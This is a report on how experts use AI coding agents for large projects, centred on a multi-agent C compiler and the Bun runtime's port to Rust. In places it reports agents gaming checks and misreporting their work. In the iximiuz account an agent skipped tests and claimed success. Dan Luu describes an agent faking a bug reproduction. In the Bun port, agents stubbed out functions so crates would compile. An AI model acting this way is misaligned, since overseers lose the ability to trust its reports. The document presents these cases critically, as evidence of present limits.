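# Expert collaboration with AI coding agents: what large software projects show about present capabilities and limits

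## How coding agents work and what experts' accounts can show

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as finished. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their use has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026.

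Since late 2025, experienced engineers and researchers have given agents much larger jobs, such as writing a compiler or translating a whole program into another language, and have published detailed accounts of the work. These accounts are some of the best evidence of what agents can do, but they are easy to misread. Producing 100,000 lines of code overnight from a complete specification is a different achievement from producing them with an expert correcting the agent every day.

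### The agent loop

The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* use the example of a command-line program that crashes whenever someone runs an empty search. The developer starts the agent in the project's folder and types a short request saying that empty searches should print no results and return 0, other searches should behave as before, and the agent should ask before changing how people call the program.

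The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, feedback and further tasks. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes this process for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness adds other text to the request, including standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of which folders the agent may change, and sends it all to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends all of it back to the model.

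To fix the search bug, the model would first call tools to find the code that handles queries and open the file. It would then edit the code and run the test suite, a collection of automatic checks that the program behaves as intended. If the result is "2 failed, 14 passed", that line and the error messages go back to the model, which can use them in its next edit. The cycle repeats until the model sends a message without a tool call. The agent then treats the job as finished, whether or not the bug is fixed.

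The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the entire conversation each time, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. The conversation keeps growing and eventually reaches the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a much shorter version. This can lose details, so developers keep lasting rules in files that the agent reads at the start of every session.

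Willison says a basic loop takes only a few dozen lines of code. A good one takes far more work but produces better results. According to the UT Austin slides, the software company LangChain raised its agent's score on a set of 89 tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing only the harness and keeping the same model (GPT-5.2-Codex). The original agent would write a solution, reread its own code and stop. The rule that helped most made it run a check before finishing. Results on large projects therefore reflect both the model and the harness.

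A verifier is any automatic procedure an agent can use to check whether its result is right, such as a test suite, a compiler or a proof checker. Willison (2025) describes agents as "brute force tools" because, with a clear goal and a way to measure progress, they can keep trying until something works. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, used an agent this way on Liquid, a 20-year-old piece of the company's software. The agent ran about 120 experiments, with 974 tests to catch mistakes and a script to measure speed. Willison reports that the resulting code ran 53% faster on the benchmarks. But a verifier covers only what it measures, and an agent can sometimes pass it without solving the problem.

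### Three ways of working

Experts supervise agents to very different degrees. In close pairing, a developer runs one agent and reads every change before going on. The founder of iximiuz Labs, a small software company, worked this way in January 2026, mostly using Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.5. The founder, who has programmed professionally for more than 15 years, added at least 50,000 lines in a month to a system of about 100,000 lines. The agent wrote most of the new code.

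One of the new features was a profile page for authors, with a private page for editing it. The first version ran, but the founder found about a dozen faults in its roughly 2,000 lines. One was a security hole that could let a malicious link run code in a visitor's browser. The agent had also left out a required check that no two authors share a nickname, skipped the relevant tests and reported success. When the founder listed every fault in one long prompt, the agent properly fixed almost none of them. Giving it explicit instructions for one fault at a time worked well.

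In delegation with review, the agent works alone for longer. The developer describes a task, does something else, and then judges the finished result, often as a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for review before it is added to a project. The UT Austin slides recommend two separate decisions, one on the plan before any editing and one on the result. Before seeing any code, the developer should decide what evidence they will use to judge the result, because people who liked the plan tend to approve the result without checking it carefully.

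A developer can run several agents in parallel, but someone still has to read what they produce. In The Roots of Progress' *As we may vibe*, a former engineer and startup founder describes running three or four at once across two or more projects. Reviewing their work and choosing the next steps took all the writer's attention. Companies face the same bottleneck on a larger scale. The Indian Express' *The big bang* reports that one financial firm built up a backlog of a million unreviewed lines of code.

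In the third arrangement, unattended teams of agents work for hours or days while the harness assigns the tasks. The Roots of Progress recounts an experiment in which the company Cursor had a large team of agents write a web browser from scratch. Having every agent work from one shared task list was too chaotic, but the team made progress once some agents only planned and others only carried out tasks from the plan. A browser suits this approach because it has detailed public specifications. Daniel Nouri (2026) similarly writes in *The rise and fall of Fable* that hands-off work gives some of the best results where success is easy to define, as in making a piece of graphics-chip code faster, while engineers on large, serious projects still plan the work and review it closely.

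Records of ordinary use mostly show people and agents sharing the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt. The analysis covers only interactive sessions, not fully automated runs.

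The share of code that an agent writes is a poor guide to how closely the user supervises it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer kept. The paper labels these sessions "vibe coding", a term that more often means accepting an agent's code without reading it closely. Yet users meticulously corrected the agent in more than a third of these sessions.

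Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some type of agent action, such as running a command, without a close look. The survey also found that the freedom people gave their agents varied more between developers than between kinds of task. Two accounts of similar projects may therefore describe quite different amounts of human work.

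### The change in late 2025

Many developers say the way they work changed in the last weeks of 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, according to Buntz's *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, said in October that agents "just don't work". He recounts in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* that he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write about 80% of it in December.

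Better models are probably the main reason, but there were others. Martin Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, partly credits the Claude Code harness and adds that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new tools, which would make a steadier improvement look sudden. The founder of iximiuz Labs noticed Claude Code gradually becoming better than the alternatives and had made it the main tool by about October, before either model came out.

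Those models are now several generations old. In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Fable 5.2 passed a version of Gemini 4 to lead an independent ranking of AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, compared with 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic also says the model can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents.

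At this pace, a claim that agents can't do something means little without the name of the model and the date. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports on 13 observed working sessions and a survey of 99 experienced developers. The developers kept agents to a few tasks at a time and did not use them for complex work. By July 2026, the research head of Cognition, which sells an AI software engineer called Devin, said in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) that he was willing to leave Claude Fable 5 running overnight. In another article in that series, a customer at the Japanese company Rakuten makes a similar comparison, saying that earlier models were risky to run unsupervised for several hours because they did not check their own work and one early mistake could spoil everything after it. Both articles are marketing, so they are weak evidence of how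 reliable Fable 5 is, but they do show that practice had moved well beyond what the researchers saw in 2025.

### What an expert can see

Experts can judge an agent's code, which less experienced people often can't do. The first version of the iximiuz Labs profile page had a security hole, but it worked well enough that a beginner might have published it. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes a convincing video in which an agent seemed to reproduce a bug. Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that the agent had faked it.

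An expert can also say what help the agent needed and how else the work could have gone. The founder of iximiuz Labs asked Claude Code to make the company's file storage work with Google's cloud service. The task looked ideal for an agent because it was small and well defined and had fast, thorough tests. Claude Code failed twice, each time after about half an hour. Codex failed too, and ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that Google's service could not support the encryption the company needed. The next day the founder asked for a simpler version without the encryption, got one that worked, and then asked the agent to add the encryption, which it did with a few minor changes. A report that an agent had built the storage component would have been true, but it would have left out that the agent succeeded because the founder doubted the answer and split the task differently.

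An expert's success with an agent depends partly on the expert's skill, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner would get from the same model. In Anthropic's records, sessions by people who seemed to be novices at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people at intermediate level or above. Claude rated both the expertise and the success, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

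### Where these accounts mislead

People are more likely to write about a project that worked. Missing failures could matter even in a large collection, such as the sessions captured by Baumann and colleagues, which had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If a share *a* of all sessions had been abandoned without a record, and each of those deserved a zero, the true average would be 73.2 × (1 − *a*), or 65.9 if a tenth of all sessions are missing and 51.2 if three tenths are. Nobody knows *a* for published projects, and it may well be larger because people seldom write up abandoned projects. One success can therefore prove that something is possible with a given model, but not how often the same attempt would fail.

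Many of the authors also work for companies that sell the models, or for those companies' customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed on a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had done months of engineering in days. That may be true, but outsiders can't test it without seeing the code and knowing how Stripe estimated the "months". A seller's account is much stronger evidence when the code is public and other people can run it.

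Claims about time saved are weak even when the author has nothing to sell. The founder of iximiuz Labs guesses that the storage component would have taken a week by hand, but nobody built it that way to check. In an essay that Willison quotes, the writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software services firm, says he would once have charged $350,000 for a data project he did with Claude Code. That price would have covered a product manager, a designer, two engineers and four to six months of work. But Ford did the job at a friend's request, and the friend may not have needed everything a paying client would have got for that money. Some of these projects would not have been done without an agent, so it saved no time on them. One randomised trial found that developers can misjudge even whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

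### Four questions for every case

An account is much easier to interpret, and to compare with others, when it answers four questions.

1. **What specification existed?** An agent that copies the behaviour of an existing program has most of its design decisions made for it. An agent that starts from a vague idea has to make those decisions or get them from a person.
2. **What checked the result?** The answer might be a large test suite, a proof checker, an expert reading every line or nothing beyond the agent's own report. It matters too who wrote the tests and whether the agent could change or skip them.
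3. **What did the human do?** Writing one prompt and leaving is very different from choosing the design, splitting up the tasks and rejecting bad work. Building the harness counts as well, even if nobody touched the code afterwards.
4. **What was still wrong at the end?** Code can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard for the next person to change. Some of these faults appear only after months of use, so an account published in the week a project finished can give only part of the answer.

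## A C compiler written by sixteen parallel agents

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen agents write a C compiler in two weeks without anyone working alongside them. The agents ran on the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can compile Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. Carlini describes the method and its failures in detail in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, and the code is public, so compiler engineers could check it.

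### What a compiler does

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can carry out. Given the C statement `b = a / 3;`, the compiler first parses the text to determine that it should divide `a` by 3 and store the answer in `b`. It then checks whether `a`'s type allows negative values, because types that do need a different division instruction. Next it rewrites the statement in an intermediate representation, a simple internal language in which it can rearrange the program to run faster. From that it produces instructions for one type of processor, and an assembler converts them to binary. The compiler handles the many source files of a large program one at a time, and a linker joins the results.

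Mistakes in a compiler are unusually hard to notice and trace. If the compiler picks the wrong division instruction, a correct program gives a wrong answer without any error message, and the programmer will probably look for the bug in their own code.

Carlini asked for a compiler written from scratch that could optimise code, build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and replace GCC, the free compiler that Linux developers normally use. He specified a few design features, including the type of intermediate representation, and left the agents to work out how to build them. The request was short, but C has a published standard, and GCC's behaviour settles many questions the standard leaves open.

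### The loop, the locks and the tests

Claude Code usually does part of a long job and then waits for a person to respond. Carlini's harness avoided this wait with a short script that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Every session used the same prompt, with instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of the work, choose what to do next and continue until the compiler was perfect. One agent accidentally ran a command that killed its own loop.

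Each agent had its own copy of the code and shared changes through Git, the standard system for tracking versions of software. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and the agent that made it had to pick another task. After finishing a task, an agent merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the task's text file.

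The agents had no other way to communicate, and no agent was in charge. Cursor's browser project had needed separate planning agents, but Carlini's agents mostly took the next obvious problem. This probably worked because a compiler's test suite divides up the job. When hundreds of independent tests are failing, each agent can take a different one.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave the agents. If the tests were wrong, the agents would solve the wrong problem, so he collected good test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. The tests also had to suit the agents' limited context windows. They printed a few lines at most and sent the details to a log file, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a text search would find both. Since each session started with no memory of earlier ones, the agents also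 had to keep notes on the state of the project.

Agents can't tell how much time is passing, and Carlini found that they would spend hours running tests. The harness therefore had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could see when its latest change had broken a test in that sample, but it would not detect a broken test outside it. Different agents got different samples. If sixteen agents draw independent 10% samples, about 81% of the tests will be in at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

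Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini responded by adding a stricter automatic check that changes had to pass before going into the shared code.

Some agents had special roles. One merged duplicate code, because language models often reimplement existing functions. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produced, the documentation, and how the project's structure would look to an experienced Rust programmer.

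A note in Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the project's public code page, says that Claude wrote all the code and that the human never helped it debug or commented on the quality of its work. That claim does not rule out other human work. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* pointed out that an engineer still had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way forward when all sixteen agents got stuck.

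The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The model read 2 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and wrote 140 million, or 1,400 for every line of the finished compiler. A line of code is usually about a dozen tokens long, so nearly all the output must have been reasoning, commands and code that isn't in the final version.

### Getting unstuck on the Linux kernel

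Once the compiler passed 99% of its test suite, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile. This went well, but the agents stopped making progress when they all moved on to Linux.

The kernel is one enormous program, and a failed build doesn't produce a list of separate problems that agents can divide among themselves. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it in its own way and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

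Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle, a trusted program whose output is compared with that of the new one. Because a compiler handles each source file separately, the two compilers can each build part of the same kernel. The new harness compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of them with GCC and tried again.

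Suppose the kernel has 2,000 files and Claude's compiler miscompiles exactly one of them. In the first round, each compiler handles 1,000 files. If the kernel crashes, the bad file is among Claude's 1,000, and if it runs, the bad file is among GCC's. In the next round, Claude's compiler handles half of the 1,000 remaining suspects and GCC handles everything else, which narrows the suspects to 500. Eleven rounds are enough to find the file, since 2¹¹ is 2,048, while checking one file at a time could take almost 2,000 builds.

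The random selection let the agents work in parallel. If twenty files out of 2,000 are bad, a kernel built entirely with Claude's compiler will keep failing until someone fixes them all. A random selection of 100 files contains one bad file on average, usually a different one for each agent.

This fixed the individual files, but some pairs still failed together even though each file worked when GCC compiled the other. Carlini doesn't say why. Perhaps each file used slightly more memory than GCC's version would have, and only the two together exceeded some limit. Simple halving often can't find such a pair, because if the two files are in different halves, both halves pass the test.

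For these, Carlini used delta debugging, which removes groups of files and keeps those still needed to cause the failure. If the 2,000 files are split into quarters, with A in the first and B in the third, the kernel still crashes when GCC compiles the second quarter. None of those 500 files is therefore needed for the crash, and the same is true of the fourth quarter. That leaves 1,000 files, including A and B, and the process repeats with smaller groups. Testing every possible pair would have taken almost two million builds.

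All of this depended on already having a working compiler. An agent porting a program such as Bun can likewise compare its work with the original, but a team writing the first compiler for a new language would have no existing compiler to check against.

### What still didn't work

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including GCC's "torture tests". It could compile several large programs, such as the databases PostgreSQL and Redis and the video software FFmpeg, and could compile and run the game Doom.

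The compiler that Opus 4.6 wrote could not compile all of Linux for x86 by itself. x86 processors start in a 16-bit mode, so the kernel needs a small piece of 16-bit code, which Linux limits to 32 kilobytes. The compiler could produce correct 16-bit code, but it came to more than 60 kilobytes. The compiler therefore called GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. It didn't need this help for ARM or RISC-V.

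The assembler and linker were also unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's to make the demonstration video. Even with all optimisations enabled, Claude's compiler produced less efficient code than GCC does with all of them disabled.

Compiler optimisation can affect whether a program works as well as how fast it runs. *evaluating claude c compiler* (2026) tested a function that called itself 10 million levels deep. The function crashed when compiled with Claude's compiler or with GCC's optimiser off, but it finished when compiled at GCC's highest optimisation setting, which saved enough memory to prevent the crash.

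Some gaps would be hard for a user to spot. C has a marker for data that several parts of a program may change at the same time. According to the code page, Claude's compiler accepts the marker but treats the data as ordinary, so a program that relies on it could compile without errors and then fail occasionally.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that already worked. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

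Those limits had changed quickly. Carlini had given this task to every model in the Claude 4 series. The Opus 4 models before 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but it still couldn't compile any large real program. A compiler that could build Linux followed only about ten weeks after Opus 4.5 was released. But Carlini doesn't give the budgets or harnesses for the earlier attempts, and a better harness may account for some of the improvement.

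### What compiler engineers found in the code

Chris Lattner created LLVM, one of the two most widely used compiler systems, and its C compiler, Clang. He reviews the agents' code in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) and calls the project a milestone, mainly because the agents kept a large system coherent across many interacting parts. The first major change to the code laid out the basic architecture almost all at once. Lattner compares the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and sees "nothing novel" in it.

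Lattner was more interested in the mistakes, which included a "toy" code generator and an optimiser that reads back the finished assembly text instead of working on the intermediate representation. Worst of all, the compiler didn't seem to read the system's header files, which describe the functions that the operating system and standard libraries provide. Real headers are messy and hard to parse. The agents had apparently hard-coded whatever their tests needed from them, so Lattner expected the compiler to do badly on other programs.

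John Regehr, a computer scientist whose research group builds tools for finding compiler bugs, tested part of that. The group's fuzzers, Csmith and YARPGen, automatically generate large numbers of random C programs to check whether a compiler translates them correctly. Someone had already reported on the project's page that Claude's compiler got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong.

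Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen in a loop, cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to fix the bug. One bug involved the expression `-8u`. The `u` means the number can't be negative, so in 32 bits the result should wrap around to 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as −8. Regehr says you would not find bugs this basic in a serious compiler.

After 11 fixes, testing with about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs found no more wrong translations. With no failures in 200,000 random tests, the true failure rate on programs like these is very probably below 1 in 60,000. Regehr had given Codex only the short failing programs and some good compilers for comparison, and had half expected clumsy patches that made things worse. Codex went badly wrong once, on an invalid test program, and Regehr discarded that attempt.

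This is a better result than Lattner's review suggests. Regehr showed that the compiler's handling of ordinary C code could be repaired, although the agents could easily have built something too closely tied to its tests for that. But the random programs use only part of the language, so they are weak evidence about the rest, including the system headers. Regehr still thinks the compiler isn't even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers.

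### Had the model seen it all before?

The most common objection to the experiment is that C compilers are close to an ideal task for a language model. Textbooks explain how to build them, GCC and LLVM are open source, and decades of work have gone into the test suites. Lattner similarly argues that compilers are easier for a model to learn because they have clear layers and consistent names, and because it is usually obvious whether a change has worked.

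Carlini answers that the agents had no internet access at any point and that the compiler uses nothing beyond Rust's standard library. He calls this a "clean-room" implementation, a term that usually means the programmers have never seen the original code. Without internet access, the agents could not have downloaded GCC's source and translated it, but the model may have memorized that source in training. Lattner says that LLVM and GCC are clearly in the training data and that Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. Others have found headers and utility code that closely resemble existing versions.

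Lattner, who learned from GCC when building Clang, sees nothing wrong with learning this way. But it means the experiment can't show whether Opus 4.6 would do much worse on an equally large program that nobody has written before.

But knowing how compilers work doesn't make writing one easy. Regehr quotes the computer scientist George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on software that parses and analyses C and was still fixing bugs a year later. Regehr thinks plenty of programmers couldn't write a compiler as capable as Claude's in six months. Some enthusiasts went further and compared the agents' two weeks with GCC's 37 years of development. As the software executive Steve Sinofsky replied in the debate InfoQ covers, GCC already worked in 1987, and its developers spent the following decades keeping up with new processors, new features and changes to the language.

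### What later models have changed

The agents dealt with one of the limits. According to the project's code page, the compiler now uses its own assembler and linker by default and passes all 237 of PostgreSQL's regression tests with them. GCC is now an optional fallback for the 16-bit code, which suggests progress on that limit too, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the new code fits into 32 kilobytes. Claude wrote this documentation, which opens with a warning that some of it may be false.

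A much cheaper model has since written another C compiler in Rust. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a specification, several test suites and an empty project. After 123 hours it had written 219,676 lines, for $44.38 in model fees. At first the compiler handled 61 of 100 Csmith programs correctly and mistranslated six. By the end it handled 93 correctly, and the other seven timed out with Clang as well. All 93 still worked in a later check.

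That is about 450 times cheaper than Carlini's project, but the DeepSeek compiler targeted only x86 processors, and Huang and colleagues don't list Linux among the programs they tested it on. Their result still shows that building a working C compiler no longer requires a frontier model or a large budget.

The best comparison between models uses a different task. *js262-faceoff* (Seconds_0, 2026) gave each model eight hours, plus an hour to finish up, to write a JavaScript engine (the software that runs JavaScript programs) in C from scratch. The goal was to pass as many as possible of 91,280 official test cases, and nobody helped the agents after the first prompt. GPT-5.5 passed 45.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 65.1%, Opus 4.8 passed 88.9%, and Claude Fable 5 passed 97.7%. The last two beat QuickJS-NG, an established engine that people wrote over several years, which passed 86.2%.

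Agents still broke old features. In a later round, eight runs started from the same engine and tried to fix its remaining failures without breaking anything that worked. Five broke something and were disqualified. All five had relied on samples of the tests, much as Carlini's agents did with the fast option. Only the winner ran the full suite. In another round, several agents made the engine more than four times faster without breaking any tests, so newer models can also speed up slow code when they can measure its speed. Most of these results come from one run per model. When Seconds_0 repeated the speed round, results from unchanged set-ups varied enough that small differences between models mean little.

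By the autumn, people were using agents to build operating systems as well as compilers. For the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic had the model coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days. They built a prototype operating system with drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. This list of features doesn't show how well any of them work, though.

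More is known about Ginux, a new kernel that can run existing Linux programs. Gregory Kurtzer, a co-founder of the Linux distribution CentOS, built it in October 2026 using OpenAI's Codex. Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026) reports that the 139,000 lines of code took 11 days and cost about $8,000. Ginux can start Rocky Linux 10, a full operating system, and on most speed tests it came within about 10 or 20% of the real Linux kernel. Kurtzer was much more involved than Carlini had been. He chose the architecture, set the checks that each stage had to pass and worked out what the failures meant. He says that unguided vibe coding would not have worked, and that established kernels are still hard to replace because of their hardware support, compatibility and years of maintenance.

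## The port of the Bun runtime from Zig to Rust

Bun is a free program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles a project's files for release. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used coding agents to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Porting means translating the code into another language while keeping the program's behaviour the same.

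*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The port took 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Unlike Carlini's compiler, an experiment that nobody had to rely on, Bun already ran other companies' products, so mistakes in the port could break them.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port, so he was describing his employer's product. Anthropic's staff don't pay for their tokens (Willison, 2026), and few outsiders could have afforded to try the same thing on a hunch. But Bun's code is public, and many people have since run the Rust version.

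### Why Sumner wanted to leave Zig

A program takes blocks of memory when it needs them and should give each one back exactly once. If it never gives a block back, it leaks memory, and its memory use slowly grows. If it gives a block back twice, or keeps using one after giving it back, it can crash or corrupt other data. JavaScript manages memory automatically, while Zig leaves it to the programmer. Bun mixes the two, so its developers constantly had to work out which one was responsible for giving back each block.

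The Bun team often made mistakes in managing memory. In the last Zig version, 1.3.14, they fixed a crash that happened when a program reset a compression stream before an earlier write had finished. Another bug leaked about 6.5 kilobytes every time a program called a certain network function. The team already ran a memory checker on every change and fuzzed Bun around the clock, but these methods only find bugs after someone has written them.

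Rust prevents many of these bugs earlier. In Zig, a programmer has to write a clean-up instruction everywhere one is needed and can easily forget. In Rust, they write the clean-up code once for each type of data, and the compiler inserts it wherever a value goes out of use. The compiler also rejects ordinary code that uses memory after freeing it. Sumner doesn't blame Zig for Bun's problems, since few other programs combine automatic and manual memory management in this way.

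Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no time for bug fixes or new features. The team had planned to enforce stricter rules in Zig. He disliked that plan and decided to spend a week testing whether Anthropic's new model could do the port, though he didn't expect it to work. On 5 May, as heise's *AI Porting* (2026) reports, he told worried users that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out", but he merged the code nine days later.

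### A guide, a table and three files

Before any translation began, Sumner decided to port everything at once, because replacing Bun piece by piece would have required a lot of temporary code to connect the old and new parts. He also decided to translate as literally as possible and leave style improvements for later, so that people who knew the Zig code would recognise the Rust code.

These decisions gave the agents an unusually complete specification. They could find out almost anything about what a piece of Rust should do from the matching Zig file. Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and tested Bun from the outside, so the same tests could check both versions.

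Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Gergely describes the guide in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* as a file of about 600 lines with very specific rules. For example, it banned Rust's standard modules for files and networking because Bun has its own. It also let agents rearrange code to satisfy Rust's memory checks if they left a note for whoever compared the two versions later.

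The guide could not settle how long each piece of data stays valid, known as its lifetime, which was one of the hardest questions. Rust requires this information, but the Zig code often didn't state it. Sumner had agents trace where the program used each field of every data structure in Bun and propose a lifetime for it. Two other agents checked each difficult proposal, and the results went into a table for the translating agents to consult. After another round of checks for conflicts between the table and the guide, Sumner read both himself.

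The next step was a trial on three files. According to Anthropic (2026), a guide based on this and other ports, one agent translated the files by following the rules, while another translated them as a senior Rust engineer would. A third agent compared the two versions and wrote new rules from the differences. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files. Anthropic recommends throwing the trial translations away, since their only purpose is to improve the rules.

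### Sixty-four agents in four folders

The full translation went wrong within about two minutes because many agents were working in the same folder and running git commands that are normal for a programmer working alone. One agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all unfinished changes in the folder, including those of the other agents. Another ran the command that brings stashed changes back, and an agent then ran `git reset --hard`, which discards unfinished changes.

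Carlini had avoided this problem by giving each agent its own copy of the code, but Bun's repository was so large that 64 copies would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude change the instructions so that each agent could use Git only to save the specific file it had worked on, and could not run the Rust compiler or any other slow command. He then divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents in each.

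With those rules in place, the agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet. Nobody had tried to compile it, because each compilation took minutes and a file could not compile properly until the files it depended on existed. According to Anthropic, the agents marked anything they could not translate confidently and left it for the next stage.

Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and read their output. When he found a fault, he usually changed the instructions that had caused it and left the repair to the agents. If an agent misunderstands a Zig pattern that occurs in 200 files, adding a sentence to the guide and translating those files again can fix all of them, without the need to correct each one separately.

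### Adversarial review

At each stage, at least two agents other than the one that wrote the code reviewed the change before it went into the shared code. Each reviewer had a separate context window and the sole job of finding reasons why the change was wrong. Another agent applied their corrections. Sumner calls this adversarial review.

The separate context windows are important because an agent that has just written some code still has its reasons for writing it that way in its context. If one of those reasons is mistaken, the agent may miss the mistake when it rereads the code. Sumner's reviewers saw the change without the author's reasoning and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. During the file-by-file translation, they also had to check that the Rust behaved like the Zig original.

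One of the bugs they caught was in the code Bun uses to start other programs. When Bun no longer needs the pipe that carries a program's output, it calls libuv, a C library, to close it. libuv keeps the pipe's address, closes the pipe a moment later and then calls a function that frees the memory.

In the new code, the variable holding the pipe went out of scope straight after Bun made the request, so Rust automatically freed the memory. libuv would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. Sumner wanted automatic freeing in order to remove this kind of bug, but here it created one. The compiler accepted the code because it can't check what a C library will later do with an address. A reviewer noticed the problem, and the fix was to stop Rust from freeing that pipe automatically.

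This example makes a good case for the method, but Sumner doesn't say how often the reviewers missed real bugs or reported false ones. He also didn't port the same files without reviewers for comparison. All the agents were versions of Claude, so a reviewer could easily share a misunderstanding with the agent that wrote the code, especially about two lines of code that look the same, and several bugs of that kind got through.

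### Compiler errors as a work queue

When the agents had translated everything, they began trying to compile it. Zig had compiled Bun as one unit, but Sumner wanted to divide the Rust version into about 100 units, called crates, so that it would compile faster. Rust doesn't allow crates to depend on each other in a circle, and Bun's code had many of these circular dependencies. Sumner ran one set of agents to decide where each piece of tangled code belonged and another to move it. After that, the compiler could check much more of the program, and it reported about 16,000 errors.

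The 16,000 compiler errors, a miserable amount of work for a person, made a useful to-do list for a large group of agents because the compiler gives the file and line of each error and can confirm when it is gone. A script ran the compiler, saved the errors and grouped them by crate and file. In each group of four agents, one fixed a batch of errors, two reviewed the changes and one applied the corrections. Sixteen groups ran in parallel, so half of the 64 agents were reviewers. Gergely says they worked from midnight until 11:30 the next morning, mostly while Sumner and his colleagues slept.

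Sumner had asked for all the crates to compile, and some agents took a shortcut by replacing functions that had errors with stubs. A stub compiles and has the right name and inputs, but it doesn't do the function's work. Agents also began to write long comments explaining why a workaround was acceptable.

Sumner used those comments to catch the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any change that needed a paragraph to justify it and to have the code fixed instead. The problem stopped within a few hours. He could do this because he was reading the agents' work, and the error count would have fallen just as much with the stubs left in.

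### From a crash at start-up to six platforms

The first version that compiled crashed as soon as it started. Agents fixed the crashes one command at a time until Bun could run a test file, then they worked through the failing tests. On Linux, the suite had more than 60,000 tests, with almost 1.4 million checks.

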